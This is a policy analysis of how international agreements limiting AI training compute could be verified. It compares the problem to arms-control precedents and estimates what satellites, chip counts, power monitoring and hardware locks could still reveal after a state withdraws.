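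The cluster is a large industrial installation with thousands of chips, a power supply and a cooling system, so it is more like an enrichment plant than like the model it produces. The comparison has limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips. Still, inspectors can count the chips and watch them being crushed. A copied model also needs chips to run, although running one copy takes far fewer than training did. Control over hardware therefore limits how widely a state can use a copied model, even when nobody can find the copy.

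### Enough access, but not too much

Arms races waste money that rivals could save by agreeing to limits, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, their own government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or arming faster, than keep the agreement. If catching cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

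Their model gives the condition under which a state won't cheat secretly. Let *p* be the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and *d* the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. The attempt costs *k*. Success is worth *G* more to the state than being punished, and the agreement creates a benefit *S* that the other side can withdraw. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state complies if

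(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is what a state that cheats can expect to lose. It loses *S* if monitors catch it. It also loses *S* if it succeeds, because a newly armed state reveals its weapon to gain bargaining power. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If *p* is 0.1, monitors need at least a 22% chance of catching an unfinished attempt. If *p* is 0.2, they need about 63%. Monitors therefore need to watch a state much more closely if it can succeed quickly, and an owner of enough chips can finish a large training run within weeks.

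The security risk of an inspection depends on what other secrets the state keeps in the same place. In the 1990s, the Iraqi office in charge of concealing weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections of the office and of Saddam's palaces, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. A state that bars inspectors from a data centre may be protecting intelligence work that runs on the same chips, and the other parties would struggle to tell this from cheating.

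States can avoid the trade-off when they can see enough without inspections. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance, because battleships took years to build and shipyards built them in the open. They failed to limit air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so inspectors would have had to go inside, and Britain feared that inspections would expose how small its military stores were.

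Coe and Vaynman's model also allows a state to leave openly. A state that has admitted inspectors can cheat secretly, or it can shut them out first and then arm. Shutting them out brings immediate punishment but stops the other side from exploiting the access, so it benefits the state only if that access gave the other side a military advantage. The more inspectors learn beyond what they are looking for, the stronger the state's reason to leave. Very intrusive monitoring can therefore help cause withdrawal.

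### Which technologies make the trade-off worst

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since traced the severity of the trade-off to two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When they are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors learn about other things in the process.

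Missiles in silos are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few other uses, which makes them the best candidates for arms control. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so states can let inspectors in without revealing much else. Naval technology is integrated into the civilian economy, but warships are easy to distinguish from civilian ships, so states could watch them from a distance. Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons are widely used and hard to distinguish from their civilian counterparts. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found almost no agreements in it.

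A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American negotiators had stopped demanding inspections. AI developers could in principle make a similar separation by doing their largest training runs in registered buildings used for nothing else, although leaving a building idle between runs would be expensive.

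Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that AI will fall into the dead zone concerns limits on military AI systems. If every training run above 10^26 operations must be reported, whatever its purpose, inspectors don't have to distinguish military models from civilian ones, though they do have to distinguish training from answering users' requests. Integration remains just as much of a problem, because one cluster may serve a chatbot company, a university and an intelligence agency in the same week. So violations would be easier to detect under a disclosure regime than under a ban on military AI, but the risk of espionage would be much the same.

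### Biological weapons, the hard case

The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge the laboratory's purpose. The convention entered into force in 1975 without any inspections.

In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to look for ways of checking compliance. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) evaluated 21 measures, from satellite surveillance and reading scientific publications to interviews, laboratory sampling and medical examinations. The experts agreed that no single measure could conclusively distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, and that some couldn't distinguish them at all on their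 own. Combining measures could work better, since a declaration, for example, tells inspectors what to look for, but some combinations made the weaknesses worse. The experts also struggled to agree on lists of agents, which many of the measures would require.

Trade secrets were another concern. Britain held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and the Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine plant. All three governments reported that the access had not compromised commercial secrets. This is useful evidence that inspectors can work in sensitive plants, but it comes from friendly countries with little reason to spy on each other.

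Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, site visits and investigations. Their mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible". On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. Two of his reasons, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), were that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Arms Control Association reported that Mahley ruled out supporting the text "even with changes". Biology was only part of the problem, since governments also disagreed about export controls and research on defences against biological weapons.

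Mahley stressed that the ban itself still bound all 143 members, according to USINFO. The convention therefore survives legally but provides almost no verified information. Its legal survival has done little to prevent cheating, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls its violation notorious.

Inspectors have an easier task if an AI regime covers only the size of training runs, which is measured in operations and doesn't depend on why the developer trained the model. If they had to determine whether a model was intended for attacking power grids, they would face the same problem as with a fermenter, whose purpose they also have to judge.

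### How doubt can feed on itself

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that the usual problems of verification make one another worse in AI. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and assumes both want early warning.

The process starts when a country fears that its disclosures will leak sensitive information. Suppose a country has a cluster of 200,000 H100s and reports every hour how many are in use. Its security service objects that the hourly figures reveal when the country's laboratories start and finish experiments. The country then switches to monthly averages, rounded to the nearest 10%.

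The restricted data leaves doubt because rounding can hide nearly 10,000 chips, and 10,000 H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can now describe to their legislature a concrete way the first country could cheat. They demand stronger proof, such as a continuous record of what each chip is doing. This would be more intrusive than the hourly figures, so the first country's security service objects even more strongly.

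As AI improves, a monitor with better analytical tools can find a hidden training run in poorer data, but it can also infer more from data that looked harmless. For example, it might combine records of chip outages with satellite pictures and job advertisements to estimate how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected country has to plan for the worst case, so it may offer less data as the monitor's tools improve.

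Technical evidence can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. In the invented case, the 10,000 hidden chips would matter a great deal if the threshold were 10^26 operations, but if the countries cared only about runs of 10^27, the same chips would need eight years and the rounding would be harmless.

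Daley's argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy, and doubt doesn't always raise the standard for verification, particularly when both sides would have to meet it. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such inspections at home. In the second round, the two sides settled for less access, after each had decided that the smaller package was safe enough and good enough.

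### Filterability and its limits

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should be able to get the information needed to verify compliance without learning the secrets around it, and the inspected party should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore everything else isn't enough. Designers would have to test what leaks when a monitor asks the same question many times or combines the answers with other data.

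Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors at a Soviet missile plant used a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed a similar approach for military drones. Inspectors would read only the code that fires the weapon and trace where its commands come from. They would treat everything else as a closed box and assume that an AI might control it.

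*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a small software version. The system signs a declaration of what it is about to send to the provider of an AI service, and the user can read the same text. In a test, the messages that an outside receiver captured matched the declarations. The report sent to the provider omitted the user's secret only because the AI model had replaced it with redaction marks. The system therefore proved what was sent but did not guarantee that it was harmless.

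Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filterability would work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but a whole regime would involve much more. A filter on the treaty's own channels also doesn't block information from satellites, spies and hacked emails, which an intelligence agency can combine with the filtered answer.

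Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal only their conclusion, also have limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that people want proofs of AI outputs to be both secret and quick to check, but mathematicians have found limits on how quickly some computations can be checked, even without secrecy. Daley expects his measures to slow the spiral of doubt and intrusion but not stop it.

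### Is software always harder to verify?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the pessimistic view that AI development is "fundamentally unverifiable", because developers can copy weights instantly and train in secret, and because testing for dangerous abilities requires building the dangerous system first. It considers biological weapons easier to verify because producing them requires observable facilities. VEREX gives reason to doubt that comparison, and frontier training requires observable facilities too.

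Exact copying makes a model easy to hide, but it also allows checks that nobody can perform on a warhead. A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If someone changes a single weight, the hash changes, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A developer can therefore give inspectors the hash of a model or a training log today and show them the file next year, and the inspectors can confirm it is the same file. A warhead has no equivalent of a hash, and inspectors can't take a warhead away to examine it because its owner won't reveal the design.

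Inspectors can also check that chips did the work their owner claims by repeating the computation, a method listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 1,000 equal segments and hands over a hash of the model at the end of each. Inspectors then rerun 60 segments chosen at random. If the developer falsified one segment in twenty, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. Rerunning the 60 segments would take 30,000 H100s about six days. At ten visits a year, 60 random checks under New START would have taken six years.

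These figures assume that repeating a segment gives the same result. But chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which produces tiny differences. Either the developer must make the run repeatable or the inspectors must allow some tolerance. The inspectors also need a place to repeat the work where they can't steal the weights.

Re-running declared work can also strengthen physical monitoring. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a cluster could hide considerable work if inspectors measured only its electricity use, and that inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the declared work on their own hardware to learn how much energy it needs.

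Nuclear inspectors check that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Hashes and repeated runs work very well for checking correctness but are nearly useless for checking completeness, because they can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all traffic into and out of a cluster, but it puts undeclared computing outside its scope. To check completeness, inspectors have to count chips and look for buildings that could house them, much as they would with centrifuges.

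It remains harder to verify what a model might do than how much compute was used to train it, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board also found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while AI has no equivalent standards that all experts would accept. Any regime that promises to verify safety faces this problem, though a regime can avoid it by verifying only the size of training runs.

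Software is easier to verify than weapons for some questions and harder for others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Baker as arguing that, "with certain preparations", the difficulties of verification would fall to levels that nuclear arms control managed successfully. That seems reasonable for declared runs on known clusters, but too hopeful for weights that someone has already copied.

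### What changes when a party leaves

Nearly all the checks that work better on software than on weapons need the developer's cooperation. After a state withdraws, foreign inspectors can't repeat its new training runs or compare its new models with their hashes. Satellites can still photograph missile silos without anyone's consent. They can photograph data centres too, but the pictures don't show what the chips are computing. Inspectors who rely on exact software checks may therefore know more than arms inspectors before a withdrawal, and less afterwards.

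Hashes from before the exit keep some of their value. If an employee later leaks a training log, the remaining parties can compare it with the hash and learn whether it is the log that the developer committed to. (The developer may still have written false entries in the first place.)

Inspectors of weapons or software can't give back what they have learned, but Daley adds that an adversary may store data now and analyse it with future AI systems. A state deciding whether to join has to consider what its rivals could extract from the records years after either side has left. This makes it risky to let an inspectorate keep full copies of members' logs, although that is the surest way to preserve evidence against a former member. The inspectorate could keep only the hashes, which reveal almost nothing, but then it would need the former member or a leaker to supply the logs.

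Some disclosures also lose their value quickly. Russia's last warhead count under New START remained useful for months because an arsenal changes slowly. A state that already owns a large cluster could make its last report on its largest training run obsolete within a month. Better training methods can make the threshold obsolete too. Daley notes that models can gain abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer. A chip count stays useful longer because a state needs time to buy more chips and build facilities to house them.

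Training information goes out of date quickly, which helps the parties that stay. A leading party that withdraws may still know how their developers trained last year's models, but this will probably help it less as methods change. The location of a data centre or a weakness in its power supply stays useful for much longer, so members have more reason to withhold those details than old training records.

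Verifying software differs most from verifying weapons in what other states can do once they discover a violation. Mittelsteadt quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who thought verification effective if it revealed a significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. When a state secretly builds forbidden missiles, they are still in known or discoverable places when other states find out. But once a state has finished a forbidden training run and copied the model, others can no longer deny it the benefit. Daley writes that a regime which detects the run this late "provides information, not a warning". That information still lets other states strengthen their defences, and it may be enough for a regime meant only to establish who has what. A regime meant to prevent the run needs checks during training.

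Copying also makes it harder for a state to rejoin the regime. A state that had left a missile treaty could rejoin by destroying its new missiles in front of inspectors, the way the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty. A state that trained a forbidden model after leaving could delete one copy in front of inspectors, but it couldn't prove that no other copy existed. The other members could count its chips and limit how many it used, while assuming that it still had the model.

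## What can be learned about training runs after a state stops cooperating

When a state shuts inspectors out, the other parties still have their existing records and whatever they can observe from abroad. That can be enough to reveal a new data centre, and sometimes to rule out a large training run for months, but it rarely shows what a known data centre is computing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres by whose agreement each one needs. National technical means, which include satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, need no approval from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which the state has to allow. Hardware-dependent methods, such as chips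 that report their location or any forbidden use, need rules that bind the chip manufacturers.

By this count, five of the ten methods outlast a withdrawal, but the departing state can weaken most of those five. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that energy monitoring requires the cooperation of electricity companies, which a government can forbid. Without that cooperation, the other parties have to steal grid data or place their own sensors. They also lose access to the state's customs records, though exporting countries still have theirs. Withdrawal affects satellite monitoring least.

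| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | What remains after inspectors leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists and is running | In use | Nearly everything |
| Electricity data | A rough ceiling on a site's computing | Usable for large sites | Whatever spies can obtain |
| Chip sales records | How many chips a state may own | In use, with large gaps | Exporters' records |
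| Reporting by the chips | Where a chip is, or what it ran | Needs much better chip security | Silence, or possibly a lock |
| Network taps | That traffic matches declared work | Research | Fingerprints of past traffic |
| Power sensors on the hardware | Whether chips are training a model | Laboratory tests and simulations | Old recordings |
| Re-running samples of work | That declared work really took place | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Findings about past runs |
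| Whistleblowers | Potentially any violation | Ready | Those who can reach the outside |

### How big a target satellites have

Suppose a state leaves and wants to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. An H100 working at 40% of its maximum speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overhead, they draw about 45 megawatts (MW).

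Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s at about 1 kilowatt per chip. The cooling equipment makes these data centres identifiable. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

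The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all of those below. Only four were below, at 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the study gives little evidence about sites of 5 or 8 MW. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the estimate is for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. If a state does try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000-chip cluster.

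The size of what the other parties must look for depends on how many training operations would worry them. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit above which training is forbidden, and these limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

| Operations in 90 days | Chips | Power | Chance of finding the site by satellite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | Very good |
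| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Good, unless the state hides it |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Poor |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | Almost none |

A state that can wait longer for the run to finish can also use a smaller site. About 7,100 chips would draw no more than 10 MW and could finish the 10^26-operation run in 405 days. Satellites therefore can't rule out the run, but they can make a fast one difficult to hide.

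A steady load of 45 MW is easy to notice in electricity data, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with an estimated average capacity of about 75 MW. Electricity records are therefore most useful for checking a building that analysts have already singled out in satellite images.

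All of this concerns finding a hidden cluster, and the leading AI states wouldn't need one. Companies now plan data centres that draw a gigawatt. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site would hold about 700,000 H100s and could complete the run in about four days. An infrared satellite would detect the building's heat, but the building also gives off heat when its chips are answering users' questions. The other parties would therefore know that the state could train the model, but would have to guess whether it was doing so. Satellites are much more useful against a state that leaves with few chips, because it has to build facilities first.

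### How long the cluster stays visible

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a model that used to take 10^26 operations takes 10^25, so the state needs 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. A 4.5-fold gain is enough to bring the original cluster down to the 10 MW line.

Researchers at Epoch AI, the group whose construction times Finke used, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to the 45 MW cluster.

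| Compute needed halves every | Months until 10 MW is enough | Months until 4.5 MW is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | 11 | 17 |
| 8 months | 17 | 27 |
| 14 months | 30 | 47 |

Better chips shorten these periods. If the state could also buy chips that did twice as much work per watt, the 17 months in the middle row would fall to about nine. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

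Training runs that produce a given ability might stay visible to outsiders for one to three years. This limit matters most if the remaining parties fear one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the run that produces it will eventually fit into a building that nobody notices. They are much better placed to get warning of the most capable model in the world, because leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to train stronger models, and their clusters have been getting bigger.

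Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty to respond by lowering its threshold over time. A lower threshold keeps the dangerous ability covered, but it also brings in many more small sites, which are the hardest for outsiders to find. They cite an estimate from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW.

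### What the checks inside a data centre leave behind

To learn what chips are doing, the verifier has to get much closer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six "layers" of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months:

1. security features built into the chips
2. network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
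3. sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Baker and colleagues intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the others still work if one fails. The layers are largely independent of one another. If an engineer breaks a chip's security, for example, the staff who know about it can still talk. But several layers depend on the host government, which can remove the taps and sensors, disconnect the chips and forbid the interviews all at once. National intelligence would continue, along with any whistleblowers who can still get a message out.

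The built-in features include confidential computing, which seals off part of the chip so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens there. The chip then signs a statement of which program it ran. Two states could agree on a program that checks a training log, run it inside the sealed part, and release only the verdict. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Harack and colleagues also rely on verification on the chip in their 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, together with inspectors, cameras and cryptographic proofs of training. After a state exits, the statements already signed remain valid, but the state has no reason to let its chips sign new ones.

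Servers in known places can also check a chip's location by sending it a request and timing the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose response arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the institute's earlier verification research, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and fake its location. A state that has openly left would disconnect the chip instead, and the other parties would learn only that it had stopped responding.

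A network tap leaves a more useful record. The recorder proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would hash and timestamp a data centre's outside traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. If the state withdraws, the verifier still has the hashes recorded up to then, which may help settle disputes about earlier work but provide no information about later training runs.

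#### Counting chip-days

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to combine several such checks. The operator lists what every chip did, and the verifier confirms enough of the list to show that the unconfirmed chip time was too little for a forbidden run.

The run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip working for one day). A data centre with 50,000 chips supplies 4.5 million chip-days in 90 days, so the verifier has to account for just over a third of them to show that the rest are too few for the run. With 500,000 chips the supply is 45 million, and the verifier has to account for 94%. Large owners therefore have to accept much more thorough checking to prove that they did not carry out the run.

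Part of that checking would be to rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". If the checking succeeds, a later withdrawal doesn't change what the inspectors established about past runs. They also know which models the state had trained before it left, and so the starting point for its later work.

#### Power tests published in 2026

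Three papers from the autumn of 2026 test whether a verifier can recognise training from the electricity that chips draw. In Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 recorded the current in five-second samples. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen. The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. They detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power when a model's weights change raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. Every disguise slowed training, by between 28% and 69%.

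*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier records what permitted work looks like on the operator's own hardware, and an algorithm flags anything that looks different. The verifier therefore doesn't have to guess which disguises an operator might use. In a test, also on one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

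One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate with confidence. But if each of 32,000 chips had its own monitor and raised false alarms at the observed rate, the verifier would receive nearly 90,000 a day. It would have to ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together. The method also requires the operator to run only permitted work during the verifier's first recording. Kimpson found that if the operator trained a model during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault.

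Both papers describe the signal as one that a verifier can measure without the operator's cooperation. This is true in the sense that the operator's software can't falsify the reading, but someone still has to attach a probe to a cable inside the server and keep it there. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring, which a state also ends when it expels inspectors.

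A meter on the cable that feeds the whole building would be less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use the fact that thousands of chips training one model work in step. About once a second, the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of metering detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

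These results come from simulated power data, and other machines with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. If the results hold up in a real data centre, they matter most before a state withdraws. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model under the best disguise took 93–267% more compute. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 174 to 330 days on the same cluster, so a state determined to train would do better to leave openly and train at full speed.

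After a state withdraws, the meter is of little use. It has to take at least two readings a second to detect the rhythm of a training run's power use. A spy might obtain the site's hourly electricity totals, but these average out the rhythm.

#### What a regime could use now

MIRI says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, while Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. Little has changed since. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites.

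A regime that started soon would therefore rely heavily on having people inside facilities, the kind of access a departing state can end most completely. Satellites could still be used to look for new construction, but their images couldn't show whether a state had switched its existing data centres back on for training or for ordinary use.

### What the last chip count is worth

A complete count of the state's chips is probably the most useful information inspectors can take home. After they leave, they can no longer verify what any chip is doing, so they have to assume that every chip is used for the forbidden run from the first day. They can then use the count to estimate the earliest date the run could finish.

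| Chips at the last count | Earliest finish, 10^26 operations | Earliest finish, 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 16 years |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 58 days |

A trustworthy count gives the other parties more than a year and a half to negotiate or prepare if the withdrawing state has 5,000 chips, but less than a week if it has 500,000. In the second case, they still have 58 days if they care only about runs ten times as large. The count therefore gives the least warning for the states whose exit matters most, and more accurate inspections would not change that.

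The count becomes outdated mainly because the state acquires more chips. Suppose the state with 5,000 chips adds 1,000 a month and puts each batch to work at once. It could finish the run of 10^26 operations in just under 10 months instead of 19. By the end of the run, it would have about three times as many chips as an accurate inventory would have shown on the day of the exit.

Better training methods make the chip count outdated more slowly at first. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, the state with 5,000 chips could wait six months for better methods and then train an equally capable model in 11.5 months. It would finish after 17.5 months, only about two months sooner than if it had started at once. A developer can't easily get the full benefit of a method discovered halfway through a run. Over three or four years, though, efficiency gains add up and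 could matter more than a modest supply of new chips.

The state could also move 5,000 chips to another building, in which case the other parties would still have the right total but would no longer know where to point a satellite.

All this assumes that the inspectors had found every chip. Public sources locate far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers the location of only 15%. They think more work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for about 30 clusters of 32,000 chips, although the missing chips are presumably scattered among many owners.

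A regime can improve what it will be able to learn after a withdrawal only while it still has access. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if members track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when a state joins. This tracking has to start before a state leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that existing proposals concentrate on preventing misuse of monitored chips and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, the two tasks that outsiders can still work on after a withdrawal.

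### What chip suppliers can still do

The other states can keep the inventory accurate for longer if they control the supply of new chips. Few companies could replace the present suppliers. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

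Export controls are a practical test of this leverage, and their record is mixed. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American controls. That averages nearly 19,000 a month, enough to supply a 32,000-chip cluster in less than two months. The estimate may be off by a lot, and the chips went to many buyers. Still, if anything like that number got through, an inventory of China's chips would have gone out of date quickly even with the controls in force.

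Governments can also loosen controls for their own reasons. The Trump administration approved exports of certain advanced chips to mainland China in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. If members of a disclosure regime counted on a chip embargo after a withdrawal, they would depend on the trade policy of the suppliers' countries.

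Suppliers have much less power over chips that the state already owns. They can withhold software updates, but the state can keep using the version it has. They can also withhold spare parts, but that takes effect slowly. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, a cluster of 32,000 would lose about 800 during a 90-day run, and the state could make up for that by starting with 33,000. Withholding parts would hurt a state that wanted to keep training for five years but wouldn't stop one that wanted a single model.

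Some proposals would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renews a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten find this feature in three of the eight proposals they compare. A related design encloses the AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof case. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its secrets, by permanently blowing fuses if necessary, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of this design could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

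Designs like these come closest to a check that still works after a state withdraws its consent, because the state would have to defeat the hardware as well as expel the inspectors. But their makers must first decide what a chip should do when it doesn't receive permission. In one variant, several parties must jointly approve a large training run before it can start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has built a prototype, and lists how to handle a signatory that stops responding as one of the open problems.

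The main problem in a regime that a party may leave is how to treat a departed state's silence. If silence counts as approval, that state can go on training. If it counts as refusal, the state could stop everyone else's training by leaving, unless the others could replace its approval key. A sensible rule would let the remaining parties approve one another's runs by majority, but then a majority could also block the runs of a member that had done nothing wrong.

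Chips already in circulation lack such locks. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking in exported advanced chips. Mondaq reports that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version. Tracking would help detect smuggling, but it wouldn't by itself let anyone switch a chip off.

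Rented computing is the exception, since a provider can cut off a customer the same day. The US rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), it also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. If the data centres comply, outsiders could learn from their customer records who trains on those chips, even if the customer's government does not cooperate. This works only for chips abroad, so a state planning to withdraw has a strong reason to bring its computing home first.

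Enforcement can also be slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, The Korea Times reports. A supplier can act within weeks once it has a reason to, but the government took much longer to request the records, and a large cluster can finish a training run in that time.

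#### When the state makes its own chips

Domestic chipmaking weakens all of this leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is currently infeasible to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips because such plants are too large and complex. But a state that has openly left the regime doesn't need secrecy. It can expand a factory openly, and the other parties will see the building without knowing how many working chips it produces.

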